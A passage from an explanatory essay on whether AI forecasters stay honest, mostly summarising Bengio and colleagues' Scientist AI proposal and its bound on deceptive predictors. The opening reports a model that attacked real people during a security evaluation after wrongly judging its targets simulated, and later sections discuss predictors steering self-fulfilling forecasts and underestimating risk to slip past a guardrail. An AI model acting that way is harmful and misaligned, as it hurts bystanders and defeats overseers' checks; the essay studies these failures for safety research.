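Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its accurate answers to direct questions were therefore a poor guide to how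 it acted when the same facts were relevant to its task.

None of these studies measured whether a model's forecasts become less honest when it expects no score. But a forecaster would need little skill at detecting tests to guess when it will be scored, because a question's wording often reveals whether anyone will learn the answer. For example, "Will the bill pass by March?" will resolve by a known date, but nobody may ever find out the answer to "Did the minister mean to keep the promise?"

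### An argument from training

People would have better grounds for trusting a forecaster's answers to unchecked questions if they knew that its training had given it no reason to lie. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to provide such grounds in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their design, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. The paper states requirements for the design and proves results about it, but does not report a trained system.

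The predictor's target is the probability an ideal Bayesian would reach after updating broad prior beliefs on a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and never on the effects those answers would have.

Ordinary language models are first trained to imitate text, much of which people wrote to persuade or please someone. Bengio and colleagues would label the data to teach the predictor the difference between "people say X" and "X is true". For a claim on a Flat Earth website that the Earth is accelerating upward, the dataset would record only that the website made the claim. The predictor would treat the claim's truth as a separate unknown, to be estimated as part of explaining why people said what they did.

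Training must also ignore the consequences of the predictor's answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. A forecaster scored on live events can gain by influencing them, as in the bank-run example. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account from LawZero, where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, compares this to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. The rule therefore forbids choosing between versions of the predictor by how well their live forecasts turned out. It also forbids training on users' approval.

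Bengio and colleagues give an example of self-fulfilling forecasts. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is accurate, so the predictor will be calibrated whichever one it publishes. It could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and its calibration record would still look perfect.

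Training that treats mirror-image futures alike cannot favour a predictor that steers to +10 over one that steers to −10. If the predictor itself has this symmetry, it can't steer to +10 at all. It would have to push right from both −5 and +5, but a symmetric predictor that pushes right from −5 must push left from +5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

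### Why coordinated deception should be rare

Even with neutral training, a deceptive predictor might arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this for harms that require many coordinated errors. Before releasing an answer, their system uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit despite this guardrail. Such a predictor would have to keep underestimating the risk to get past the guardrail.

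Their main theorem groups all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian's overall. It then states that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the predictor is still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. After training, the dangerous share in every group is therefore at most C · R, and so is the share across all groups. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The difficult part is showing that R and C are small.

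The argument for a small R is that a dangerous predictor would need a very particular pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

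The case for a small C is that training rewards only agreement with the ideal Bayesian, so it doesn't favour the dangerous predictors. Training also discourages deception, because it must include a minimum share of questions about harm, and each underestimate on them raises the loss. A deceptive predictor also has to keep its false answers consistent with its answers to paraphrases and related questions. When it reasons through intermediate statements, it must give each one a probability, so a false reassurance needs false steps to support it.

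Bengio and colleagues stress that the chatbot figures are only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. But the size of R depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If one predictor in a million had some internal feature that produced all 10,000 errors together, R could be as high as one in a million.

The number of errors needed to cause harm also matters. With the same 1% error rate, the share of predictors that give five particular false answers about dams is one in ten billion. But if any five false answers among 1,000 questions would cause the harm, most predictors would cause it by chance, since they would make ten such errors on average. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it gives little protection where one false answer is enough to cause a disaster.

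### What the argument assumes

The theorem itself needs only a limit on how far training can concentrate on dangerous predictors. To conclude that the predictor is accurate and safe to use, one also has to accept several claims about the system:

- The prior and the dataset are neutral, and nobody has selected the data to steer the predictor's later effects.
- The labelling of claims and facts works. Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve, but do not supply a finished method.
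- Statements about unobserved facts keep their intended meaning, even in subjects where the data consist almost entirely of what people said.
- With enough computation, the predictor's answers approach the ideal Bayesian's on the questions people ask.
- The ideal Bayesian would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that each add a little risk could add up to a lot.

Bengio and colleagues also say that their safety argument does not cover honest mistakes from too little data or computation, or people who misuse accurate answers. They leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. They defer agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors, to other work.

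The argument's premises do not include a calibration record. Two predictors could have the same record even if one was trained as the paper requires and the other was trained to win users' approval, and the argument would apply only to the first. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour alone. An examiner would have to inspect the data, the training objective and the rule for choosing the final version.

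### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues argue that training never rewards a predictor for trying to change the world, because the training data are fixed before training starts and such changes cannot improve its score on them. Later observations can enter the dataset for a future predictor, but they do not affect the selection of the current one. Their argument replies to the possible objection that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable system pursuing it would try to gain resources or make the world easier to predict.

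This reply concerns what training rewards, and a system can acquire goals that its training did not reward. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a goal could arise inside the predictor, but argue that it would either show up in the explanations or require a sustained pattern of errors. The theorem makes such a pattern improbable if C and R are small. Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result, that with unlimited computation the predictor matches the ideal Bayesian and is safe if the ideal Bayesian is. But this result does not cover a predictor trained with limited computation, as every real predictor is.

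Another objection is that a predictor's answers may omit things it has learned, as the probes in the previous section suggested for an existing forecasting model. Because Scientist AI uses the same language for observed and hidden facts, people can ask it directly about anything it can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what the predictor has learned may be impossible to put into words.

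Their accuracy guarantee also allows rare lies. They prove that if the predictor converges to the ideal Bayesian on typical questions, the share of questions on which the predictor is confident but the ideal Bayesian is unsure shrinks towards zero. At any finite stage of training, some such questions may remain. A share of 0.05% would mean five questions in 10,000.

Experiments could test parts of the argument. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. They could also test whether the signals that guide training happen to predict which predictors are dangerous. If they do, that would suggest that C is large. Finding many dangerous predictors in one group would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, because a search can miss rare cases.
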